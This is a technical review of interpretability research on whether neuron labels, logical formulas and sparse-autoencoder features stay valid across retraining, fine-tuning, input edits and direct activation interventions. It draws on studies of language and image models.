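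Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on the small GPT-2 at three points during training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. The final share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, so it depends heavily on the definition. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next point, though this doesn't prove that they still responded to the same thing. Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others. This is surprising because the others make up about 95% of the total, so the experiment should be repeated.

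The share could be higher in image networks, where Bau and colleagues found that single neurons align with concepts much better than random mixtures of neurons do. These studies matched activations or counted single-concept labels, so they don't measure how often a retrained network contains a neuron with the same formula.

### Concepts that outlast their neurons

A network may still represent a concept even if no neuron continues to. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked 169 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code. At each of 35 saved stages, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons (7,373) that responded most to each element. Two batches of test prompts at the same stage gave sets of neurons that overlapped by 84%, and Wilam used this overlap as the noise level.

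For all 169 elements, the sets of neurons were still changing at the end of training, by about twice as much as noise would explain. Neurons that left a set often came back, so there seems to be a lasting pool of candidates. Still, a simple classifier using the activations recognised the elements with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at the stages tested.

For 16 of the elements, Python's grammar fixes what comes next at some points. For example, a colon must follow "for x in y". The model learned to predict these symbols within the first 4% of training. At the end of training, removing an element's current neurons raised the model's error at these points by a median of 0.40 more than removing a random set of the same size, which means the model gave the right symbol about a third less probability. Removing the neurons identified 4% of the way through training raised the error by only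 0.14, too little to distinguish from the effect of removing a random set. The outdated list of neurons therefore gave little control over a concept that the model still used.

Drift matters only to someone who keeps training the model, because a finished model doesn't drift. The model also trained at a constant learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. When the developers lowered the rate in a separate branch, the sets of neurons changed more slowly, but the training data changed at the same time and could be the cause. A set of 7,373 neurons is also much coarser than a single neuron with a good label.

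Wilam's classifier suggests that one could avoid the problem by controlling a concept through its direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. Someone would still have to find the direction again in each new version of the model. That takes little effort, but Ramaswamy and colleagues' classifiers gave nearly unrelated directions for the same concept when trained on different datasets.

### Sparse autoencoders

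A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts. Suppose a layer outputs a list of 768 numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features approximates it as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄.

Here b is a fixed list of 768 numbers, dₖ is the direction of feature k, and zₖ is how active the feature is. An encoder calculates each zₖ from x with a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts all the weights to make the approximation close while keeping nearly every zₖ at zero. Some versions penalise the total activity, and others, called TopK, keep only a fixed number of the largest values. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept, unlike a polysemantic neuron. They then label the features much as they label neurons.

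Sparse autoencoders also start from random weights, so two of them can split up the same network's activations differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) paired each feature in one autoencoder with exactly one in another to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its direction and its encoder weights both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Some of these had good explanations, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a good explanation doesn't mean that a feature will reappear.

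Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that much higher consistency is possible with the right design. Their TopK autoencoder reached an average similarity of 0.80 across all matched pairs, with settings chosen for the highest consistency. This doesn't mean that 80% of features were shared. Common features matched much better than rare ones, with an average similarity of 0.964 for the most frequent group and 0.514 for the rarest.

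Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often each feature reappears by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three on the much smaller Pythia-70m. The results depend on the model, the number of features and the test:

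| Study | Model and number of features | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 | Direction and encoder both match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, about 33,000 | Same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, about 16,000 | Average similarity of matched directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, about 16,000 | Direction matches in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
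| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, about 8,000 | Direction matches in both other runs | 64% |

The design of the autoencoder also affects stability. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, the share of stable features fell from 64% to 3% when the number of features active at once rose from 64 to 256. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable in a version that penalises total activity, but it recovered 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. More training helped, but about 8% of the TopK features still almost never reappeared after 10 billion tokens.

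Stable features, the ones that reappear across training runs, have most of the effect on a model's predictions, which helps with control. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often, and removing the unstable ones still affected predictions much less. When they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labelling still gave plausible explanations, but the stable features largely disappeared. Checking whether a feature reappears therefore catches a failure that reading its label would miss.

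Training many autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict which features are stable from a single run. Six statistics, such as how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours, separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869. Someone choosing a feature to act on could use these predictions to avoid the features least likely to reappear in another run.

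### The same space with different axes

Two autoencoders can have no matching features and still represent the same subspace of the activations. For example, suppose one learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the other learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The highest cosine similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so no feature passes the 0.7 test. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and each direction in the first set is a combination of all three in the second.

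Gerasimov and colleagues think this explains much of the instability. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. In a synthetic test, features confined to a shared plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while other features reappeared in nearly all of them. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, reports an average similarity of only 0.35 between autoencoders and interprets it in much the same way.

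A shared space is less useful for control than a shared feature. In the GPT-2 experiment, the space spanned by the unstable features had an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's width. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside a space that large, so finding the space again does little to locate any one concept. Removing everything in it would also remove many other concepts.

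Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matching features from two autoencoders changes an image model's output in the same way. Li removed one feature from a layer of the model by subtracting zₖdₖ at every position, recorded the change in output, and then did the same with the matching feature from the second autoencoder. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

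| Image model and layer | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder kept its random directions. Similar weights were necessary but not sufficient for a pair to pass. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had a similarity above 0.7 for both direction and encoder weights, and 208 of them failed. Two features can have similar directions but be active on different parts of an image.

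Li also tried to reproduce each removal with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features. The shared-space argument suggests this approach, but it rarely turned a poor match into a good one. In each of the three settings, between 544 and 2,048 pairs fell below the 0.7 threshold, and at most 11 of them passed when the combination was used. This is probably because the combination must match both the feature's direction and when the feature is active. However, the autoencoders learned from only 4,000 images, and larger datasets might give better matches.

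Li found a way to screen pairs with little compute, by comparing what the two features add at the layer where the edit takes place. Predictions based on this comparison were wrong for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs in the main test. Someone who retrains an autoencoder could use the comparison to see which old interventions still apply. But these experiments all keep the underlying network fixed, and retraining the network as well would probably leave fewer matches.

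### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so neurons have a better chance of keeping their concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that when an AlexNet trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs was fine-tuned to classify scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer (54%) kept their labels. When the fine-tuning went from scenes to objects, 135 (53%) did.

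When the network moved from objects to scenes, one neuron changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Someone who still relied on the "white dog" label would now be adjusting the network's response to waterfalls. Two dog detectors came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. Of the 117 neurons that changed, 109 had a new concept that somewhat resembled the old one, most often in shape or texture. Some of the changes may be noise in the labels, since Network Dissection often gives a different label when researchers only resample the images.

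*Flash Interpretability* (2025) compares the language model Llama 3.1 8B with the version its developer fine-tuned to follow instructions. The word each neuron promotes most strongly stayed the same in 75.4% of cases. The comparison doesn't cover what activates each neuron.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, then compared activations before and after on held-out examples. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder that had learned from the original model. These are the cosine similarities at the end of training:

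| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Although the raw activations are very similar (0.960), two lists of equal length with that similarity still differ by 28% of their length. Each feature is off below a threshold, so a shift of that size can switch many features on or off. Features with no obvious connection to the task also changed. Two thousand training examples were enough to cause these changes in the first three tasks, and the tool-calling model saw only 50. Chopra treats the drop as a real change in the model's representations, but part of it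 may be because the old autoencoder no longer fits the new activations well.

Developers can limit the damage by training the model to keep its existing features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) describes fine-tuning CLIP with a penalty for adding or removing features. The original autoencoder could still reconstruct the activations, leaving at most a quarter of their variation unexplained, and the model kept more of its features than with an ordinary penalty on the size of the changes. But the fine-tuned model gave more weight to the features that mattered for the new task. A feature can therefore keep its label while its strength changes, so developers would have to measure again how far to turn it up or down.

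## Changing an input to match or break a formula

A formula predicts how a neuron will respond to inputs that nobody has annotated. If a neuron responds to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", a new picture of a brown river should activate it, and painting the river blue should lower its activation. Controlling the network also requires the network's answer to change along with the neuron. Here, a formula is stable if it still describes the neuron when people deliberately generate or edit inputs while leaving the network unchanged.

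### Drawing what a label describes

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues built *CoSy* to test the first prediction with generated pictures:

1. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draws 50 pictures from the label. The prompt is usually "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs. The neuron's grid of activations is averaged to give one number per picture.
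3. Two scores compare the two sets of numbers. One is AUROC, with the generated pictures as the examples that contain the concept. The other is the difference between the two averages, in standard deviations of the control activations.

Kopf and colleagues tested the method on output-layer neurons, each of which stands for a known class. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the correct class names had a mean AUROC of 0.98, and random class names had 0.47. Redrawing the pictures with ten different random seeds hardly changed the scores.

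They then scored several labelling methods on 50 neurons from the second-to-last layer of each network. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT scored 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. MILAN probably did badly in part because it produces labels such as "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard to draw. INVERT has an advantage because its search already maximises AUROC. All the methods did worse in the lower layers of a ResNet-18.

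INVERT can build formulas, but Kopf and colleagues limited it to one concept per neuron, and they didn't score Mu and Andreas's method. The benchmark therefore didn't test any formulas with connectives.

### How formulas score

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) filled part of this gap. In its labelling method, a language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of what the label describes, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. The language model receives the scores and proposes another label, for ten rounds. For one neuron in a ResNet-50, the best label at the start was "pool table", which scored 0.88. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46.

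For comparison, Zaigrajew and colleagues ran INVERT with one concept and with formulas of three concepts. They also joined LINE's three best labels with AND. These are the mean AUROC scores on the CoSy test, for 100 neurons per network:

| Network and training data | INVERT, one concept | INVERT, three-concept formula | LINE, one label | LINE, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
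| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Formulas scored higher than single concepts in every network, so the extra concepts help even on pictures not used in the search. But a single free-text label from LINE scored higher than both. Part of LINE's lead comes from choosing its labels using pictures from the same generator that the CoSy test uses. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its mean score across six networks fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still ahead of the formulas.

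They also measured, without generated pictures, how strongly the neuron's activations correlate with SigLIP's estimate of how well each photograph matches the label. The correlation averaged 0.051 for formulas and 0.047 for LINE's single labels, so LINE's advantage disappeared. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

It's also unclear how much logic the CoSy test captures. Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced each connective in the formulas with the corresponding word and gave the result to an image generator. Image generators often draw an object even when the prompt has "not" before its name. They can also satisfy "pitch OR tennis court" by drawing only a pitch, which leaves half of the formula untested. LINE's labels improved when joined with AND, although they were candidates for the same neuron, not conditions that all had to hold. The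 generator may treat any formula as a list of things to draw. A stricter test would generate separate pictures for each concept joined by OR, and pictures with and without each excluded concept.

The word list also affects the score. INVERT's one-concept score for the ResNet-50 trained on Places365 was 0.94 in *CoSy* and 0.84 in LINE's comparison. The two used different samples of neurons, but Zaigrajew and colleagues also point out that CoSy had added the datasets' class names to the word lists, which raised the scores.

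### How far to trust generated pictures

An AUROC of 0.88 means that, on average, a generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than 88% of the control photographs do. That is a modest standard for formulas like those Mu and Andreas search for, which describe only a neuron's top 0.5% of activations. A label could score well on CoSy even if no generated picture produced an activation in that range. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) measures the share of generated pictures that activate the neuron strongly, which is closer to what control requires.

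Zaigrajew and colleagues report that neither of CoSy's scores passes every check in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025). CoSy's scores also correlate only weakly with the SigLIP measure, and researchers still don't agree on how to score explanations.

Generated pictures may also affect a network differently from photographs. Kopf and colleagues found that generated pictures of a class activated its output neuron slightly more than photographs did, but *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports that generated pictures strongly activate fewer hidden neurons. The study paired 793 photographs with generated versions and counted how many of the neurons that respond strongly to the photographs also respond strongly to the generated versions. Some of the gap in hidden neurons is due to the counting method, which leaves out neurons that respond strongly only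 to generated pictures. Still, the result suggests that a low CoSy score can come from the generator's style as well as from a bad label.

### Removing the labelled object

An experimenter can remove the labelled object from a real picture and check whether the neuron's activation falls. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this by instructing an image-editing model to remove the concept. In a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, removing a volcano and a steam train brought the activations of two neurons labelled with those objects close to zero.

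They show examples rather than an average over many neurons. The editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, and for one neuron the activation rose in one of six pictures. When Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to scale up the test, they noticed that the edited pictures sometimes had a different resolution, which could lower activations by itself. A drop in activation is therefore weak evidence for a label unless someone has checked the edited picture.

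*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates that check in its tests of models that answer questions about pictures. A detector and a segmentation model mark the region that the edit was supposed to change. The edit counts as valid only if the picture changed enough inside that region and very little outside it.

Removing concepts from an input tests only part of a formula that contains an exclusion. To test "AND NOT blue", the experimenter has to add blue and see whether the neuron stops activating. *What is Missing?* (2026) is about such neurons, which activate when a concept is absent.

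### Editing pictures to change the answer

To change the network's answer for a given scene, Mu and Andreas looked up the last-layer neurons with the largest connection weights to that scene and read their three-concept formulas. Many made sense. For example, neurons for water, foliage and rivers contribute to "swimming hole". They aimed their edits at neurons that responded to unrelated things or seemed to rely on an accidental association in the training data.

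One of the main contributors to the prediction "swimming hole" is a neuron that detects water that isn't blue. Making the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto". The same happened in several of the four networks tested (a ResNet-18, an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365). Another neuron contributes to "clean room" and also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the ResNet-18's prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", but the edit didn't work across the other networks.

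The water example is more useful for predicting behaviour because it carries over to other networks. But the explanation came from one neuron in the ResNet-18, and the other networks don't contain that neuron. They presumably changed their answer because their shared training photographs link water colour with certain scenes, as Mu and Andreas suggest. The success therefore supports the claim that the formula reflected a real bias, but it is weaker evidence that this particular neuron produced the new answer. The igloo example is more plausibly an effect of the ResNet-18's own neurons, and for that reason it doesn't help predict how other models behave.

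Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted object in three examples:

| Picture | Pasted object | Intended answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | igloo | clean room | quite reliable |
| street | cradle | fire escape | less reliable |
| forest path | laundry machines | viaduct | sometimes another class, such as aqueduct |

The model generally kept its original answer if the pasted object was too small. The cradle probably works through the neuron for vertical rails, whose formula includes "cradle". If so, a formula can lead to a successful edit even when its words don't accurately describe what the neuron responds to. But a formula doesn't include the size or position the object needs, so someone has to find both by trial and error.

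Mu and Andreas picked these cases by hand. They didn't report how many edits they tried, or how often an edit chosen from a formula changes the model's answer across a random sample of neurons and pictures.

### Editing sentences

Mu and Andreas also used connection weights to choose edits for their language network, which judges whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Neuron 39 detects the word "nobody" in the second sentence, with an IoU of 0.465. Its weight is 0.047 for "contradicts" and −0.117 for "follows". An edit that raised its activation from 0 to 10 would raise the score for "contradicts" relative to "follows" by 10 × (0.047 + 0.117) = 1.64. The network turns scores into probabilities with exponentials, so the ratio of the two probabilities would be multiplied by e^1.64, or about 5.

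They edited one sentence pair for each of four neurons:

| Neuron responds to | Edit | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" in the second sentence | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" | follows → neither | follows → contradicts |
| words related to couches in the second sentence | adds "near a couch" to the second sentence | follows → neither | follows → contradicts |
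| "sitting" in the second sentence but not the first | drops a phrase about reaching into a golf hole from the first sentence | contradicts → neither | still contradicts |
| "inside" or "indoors" in the second sentence | changes "station" to "pool" in the first sentence | follows → neither | still follows |

The first two edits switch a neuron on and change the answer. The other two don't change the second sentence, so the neuron should stay on and the answer should stay the same, which it does. This is weaker evidence, because a network that relies little on the first sentence would also keep its answer, whether or not the neuron is on.

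Mu and Andreas note that other researchers had already found that "nobody" and "sleeping" are the words most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data. Someone who had only counted words could therefore have predicted the result of the "nobody" edit without looking inside the network. To show that a formula adds something, researchers would have to find that edits chosen from formulas succeed more often than edits chosen from word counts.

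### When a good fit marks a shortcut

To test whether neurons with better-fitting formulas help the network more, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate each neuron. In the image network, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons whose formulas had a higher IoU, with a correlation of 0.31. In the language network, accuracy tended to be lower for neurons with a higher IoU, with a correlation of −0.60.

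They attribute this to the difference in concepts. The image annotations name things such as beds and rivers, which are good evidence for a scene. The language concepts are mostly single words and parts of speech, and the relation between two sentences rarely depends on whether one word is present. If a formula made of such simple concepts fits a neuron well, the neuron has probably learned a shortcut from the training data.

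Both correlations are loose. IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy in the image network and 36% in the language network. A high IoU can also be uninformative. Neuron 473 of the language network has an IoU of 0.586 with a formula that requires little more than a noun in the first sentence and the absence of a few words from the second. Nearly every sentence pair satisfies this formula, so it would fit almost any neuron that is usually on.

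A high IoU therefore doesn't mean that a neuron is a good one to strengthen. Strengthening the language network's highest-IoU neurons might make it less accurate. Ranking neurons by IoU would be more useful for finding faults. The successful edits also expose faults, because they provoke mistakes, but they don't show that anyone can use a formula to correct the network's behaviour.

### One edit changes many neurons

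Even when an edit has the predicted effect, it can't show that the chosen neuron caused it. In the language network, changing the input changes the difference between the scores for "contradicts" and "follows" by

Σ (weight for "contradicts" − weight for "follows") × (change in activation),

where the sum runs over all 1,024 neurons in the layer. Suppose that adding "nobody" contributes 1.64 through neuron 39 and 3 through the other 1,023. The answer would probably change even if neuron 39 did nothing. If the others contributed −2 instead, the edit would push the answer the wrong way, although neuron 39 behaved exactly as its formula predicted. From the answer alone, an observer can't tell these contributions apart.

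In the image network layer that Mu and Andreas studied, several neurons can share a formula. Two of the layer's 512 neurons received "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and four received "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)". When formulas were limited to one concept, 15 neurons shared the label "pool table". Painting water blue therefore changes at least two neurons that are supposed to respond to its colour, along with every neuron that responds to blue things, the edges of the painted region or the overall brightness of the picture.

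An experimenter could record all the activations before and after the edit and calculate each neuron's share of the change. This works only in the layer just before the output. Alternatively, the experimenter could keep the input fixed and change the neuron's activation directly.

### Success rates over larger samples

The best evidence on how often pasted objects change an answer comes from Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. They describe the earlier examples, including those of Mu and Andreas, as proofs of concept that depended on human trial and error. Their method, SNAFUE, automates the search:

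1. An algorithm designs synthetic patches that make pictures of one class, such as envelopes, look to the network like another, such as cartons.
2. SNAFUE compares the activations these patches produce in the second-to-last layer with those of 265,457 natural pictures, and keeps the 300 most similar. It leaves out pictures that the network already considers likely members of the target class.
3. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 pictures of the original class, and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

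A patch's success rate is the share of pictures that the network assigns to the target class after the patch is pasted in, minus the share before. Casper and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five that the network most often confused it with, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 patches. About 19% of the best patches for each pair had a success rate of at least 50%, but only 6.9% of all the patches did. For patches cut from real pictures of the target class and selected in the same way, the figure was slightly higher, at 10.4%.

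Pasting was much harder between unrelated classes. One patch in 1,000 reached 50% when the original classes were ten kinds of clothing and the targets were ten traffic objects. The companion study, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), also describes pasting as much easier between related classes. These rates are probably a little too high, because SNAFUE chose its patches on the same 50 pictures that Casper and colleagues used to measure success.

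Still, for 4,999 of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch changed the answer for at least one picture, as it did for 87 of the 100 pairs of clothing and traffic objects. Each pair had ten patches and 50 pictures, so there were 500 chances for a patch to work. An example of a corridor that becomes a clean room could therefore come from a reliable effect or from one that works on one picture in fifty. SNAFUE doesn't use formulas, and it screens patches by their effect on the answer, which a formula can't do. A patch chosen from a formula alone might well do worse.

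Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, come closer to testing neuron labels. They measured how each neuron affects CLIP's output through the later layers and described the effect in a short list of words. A neuron might push the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they took the 100 neurons that matter most for telling the two apart and collected the 25 words with the most weight. A language model wrote descriptions that combined some of these words with a dog, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. The researchers then removed by hand any pictures that showed a deer or had no dog.

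This is how many pictures out of 100 fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs:

| True object → wrong answer | Words from the 100 chosen neurons | Words from 100 random neurons | Words most similar to the difference between the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

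On average, words chosen using the neurons worked on only about ten pictures in 100, compared with about two for words chosen without looking at neurons. The neurons therefore do add information here, which the "nobody" example couldn't show because it lacked this comparison. For birds and frogs, though, the difference is within the variation between runs.

The labels describe what the neurons promote in the output, whereas a formula describes what activates them, so formulas might do better or worse. The result also depends on many neurons. Gandelsman and colleagues found that any single neuron in CLIP has a significant effect of this kind on fewer than 2% of images, which limits what an edit aimed at one neuron can do. A formula written for one neuron at a time also can't predict interference between neurons. The same researchers point out that in a picture meant to make a bird look like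 a frog, a neuron that promotes "dog" may stay off because another neuron is promoting "frog".

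## Changing the activation of labelled neurons

Editing a picture or sentence affects many neurons at once, which is the main weakness of that method. Experimenters can avoid this by keeping the input fixed and changing a neuron directly. In this section, an explanation is stable if it predicts the effect of such a change, however the experimenter makes it and whatever input the network is processing.

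### Removing, setting and swapping

An intervention compares two runs on the same input. The first run is normal. In the second, the experimenter overwrites the neuron's activation with another number and lets the later layers carry on from there. Nothing else differs, so any difference in the output is an effect of the change. The main kinds of intervention differ in the number that the experimenter writes in:

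- Removal, or zero ablation, writes zero.
- Setting writes a chosen value, such as the neuron's average over many inputs or twice its current activation.
- Swapping, or an interchange intervention, writes the activation that the same neuron has when the network processes a different input.

Suppose that an experimenter asks a language model for the capital of France. Neuron A outputs 2.5 whatever the country. Neuron B outputs 2.5 for France and 0 for any other country. Neuron C behaves exactly like B, but the later layers ignore it. Each unit of activation in A or B adds one point to the score for "Paris". These are the changes in that score:

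| Value written in | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Average over ten countries, including France | 0 | −2.25 | 0 |
| Value from the question about Sweden | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |

Someone who only watched the activations would label both B and C as France neurons. Removal rules out C but makes A look as important as B. Replacing each activation with its average, or with its value from another question, shows that A carries no information about France, although the model needs it. Swapping also allows a more specific prediction than removal. If a group of neurons carries the country, swapping in its values from the question about Sweden should change the answer to "Stockholm", whereas removing it should only make the answer worse.

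Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons like A in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. Yavuz picked 12 neurons for their effect on multiple-choice questions about capitals. Removing all 12 shrank the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Removing the same 12 shrank the margin by 24% on ten new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because a typical activation of about 2.5 varied by only about 0.12 between questions. Removing a group of neurons can therefore have a larger effect than removing random ones, the usual comparison, even if the group carries no information about the country in the question.

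Removing a neuron can also make it look less important than it is. Earlier studies that Yavuz reviews found that later layers sometimes compensate for a missing part of the network.

### Removing neurons from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues (2020) removed neurons from a VGG-16 trained to recognise the 365 scene categories of Places365. They removed each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer in turn and measured, on training images, how much worse the network became at telling ski resorts from other scenes. The four neurons whose removal hurt most detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues then removed sets of neurons and tested the network on held-out images. Guessing would score 50% on the ski resort test and 0.27% at classifying all 365 scenes.

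| Neurons removed | Accuracy, ski resorts against other scenes | Accuracy, all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 neurons nearly eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, and keeping only those 20 preserved most of it. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 neurons most important to a category lowered the accuracy for that category to 53.0% on average.

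The intervention was also fairly well targeted, since accuracy over all scenes fell by only 0.7 percentage points. But failing to recognise every example of one category out of 365 would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, so most of the fall must be a side effect on other scenes.

This arithmetic may also explain why earlier researchers doubted that interpretable neurons matter. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) starts from an earlier finding that removing neurons selective for one class hurts overall accuracy no more than removing other neurons.

 

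Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) likewise concluded in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* that interpretable neurons are not critical to how well a network generalises. But a test of overall accuracy can easily miss a neuron that matters a lot to a few classes.

Bau and colleagues chose these neurons by their measured effect and looked up their labels afterwards. "Snow" and "mountain" make sense for ski resorts, but accuracy on ski resorts would have fallen just as much if the "snow" neuron really responded to any white slope. As *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* points out, interventions of this kind identify the neurons a model relies on but don't test whether their descriptions are right.

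### Choosing neurons by label in an image generator

In a companion experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues did use labels to choose the neurons. They ranked the neurons of one layer by their IoU with trees and removed the top 20, which reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. Buildings stayed as they were, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The researchers also forced the 20 neurons with the highest IoU for doors to a high value at one spot. If the spot was on a building, a door usually appeared, in a size and style that suited the building. Almost no doors appeared in trees or in the sky.

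This is good evidence that people can use labels for control, and the labels came from the same kind of score that Mu and Andreas use for formulas. But a generator has no input picture, so its labels describe how a neuron's activity matches the output picture, whereas a classifier's labels describe the input picture. The experimenters were therefore predicting an effect on the output from a description of the output. Even then, nearly half the tree area remained, so other neurons must also help produce trees.

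### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used each label to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on a few texts, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these top labels.

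In the observational mode, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each label, and searched a large body of text for other words that made the neuron fire. The neuron fired on 64% of the words that fit its label, and 50% of the words that made it fire fit the label. These correspond to detection accuracy and activation coverage. Their combined F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. Among these 300 labels, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

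The GPT-4 score misses these errors because it uses only ten texts, five that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". If 1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The other 95% of the time, the wrong label can get a perfect score.

One neuron had the label "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in "every Wednesday evening" but not on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. Huang and colleagues noticed that it tended to miss days that don't follow "on", and that it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on". A formula such as "(day of the week OR internet platform) AND preceded by *on*" would describe this behaviour better than the label does. Formulas also avoid vague wording such as "related to", which appears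 in more than 30% of GPT-4's labels. Huang and colleagues suggest that a rigorously defined formal language may be a better medium for explanations.

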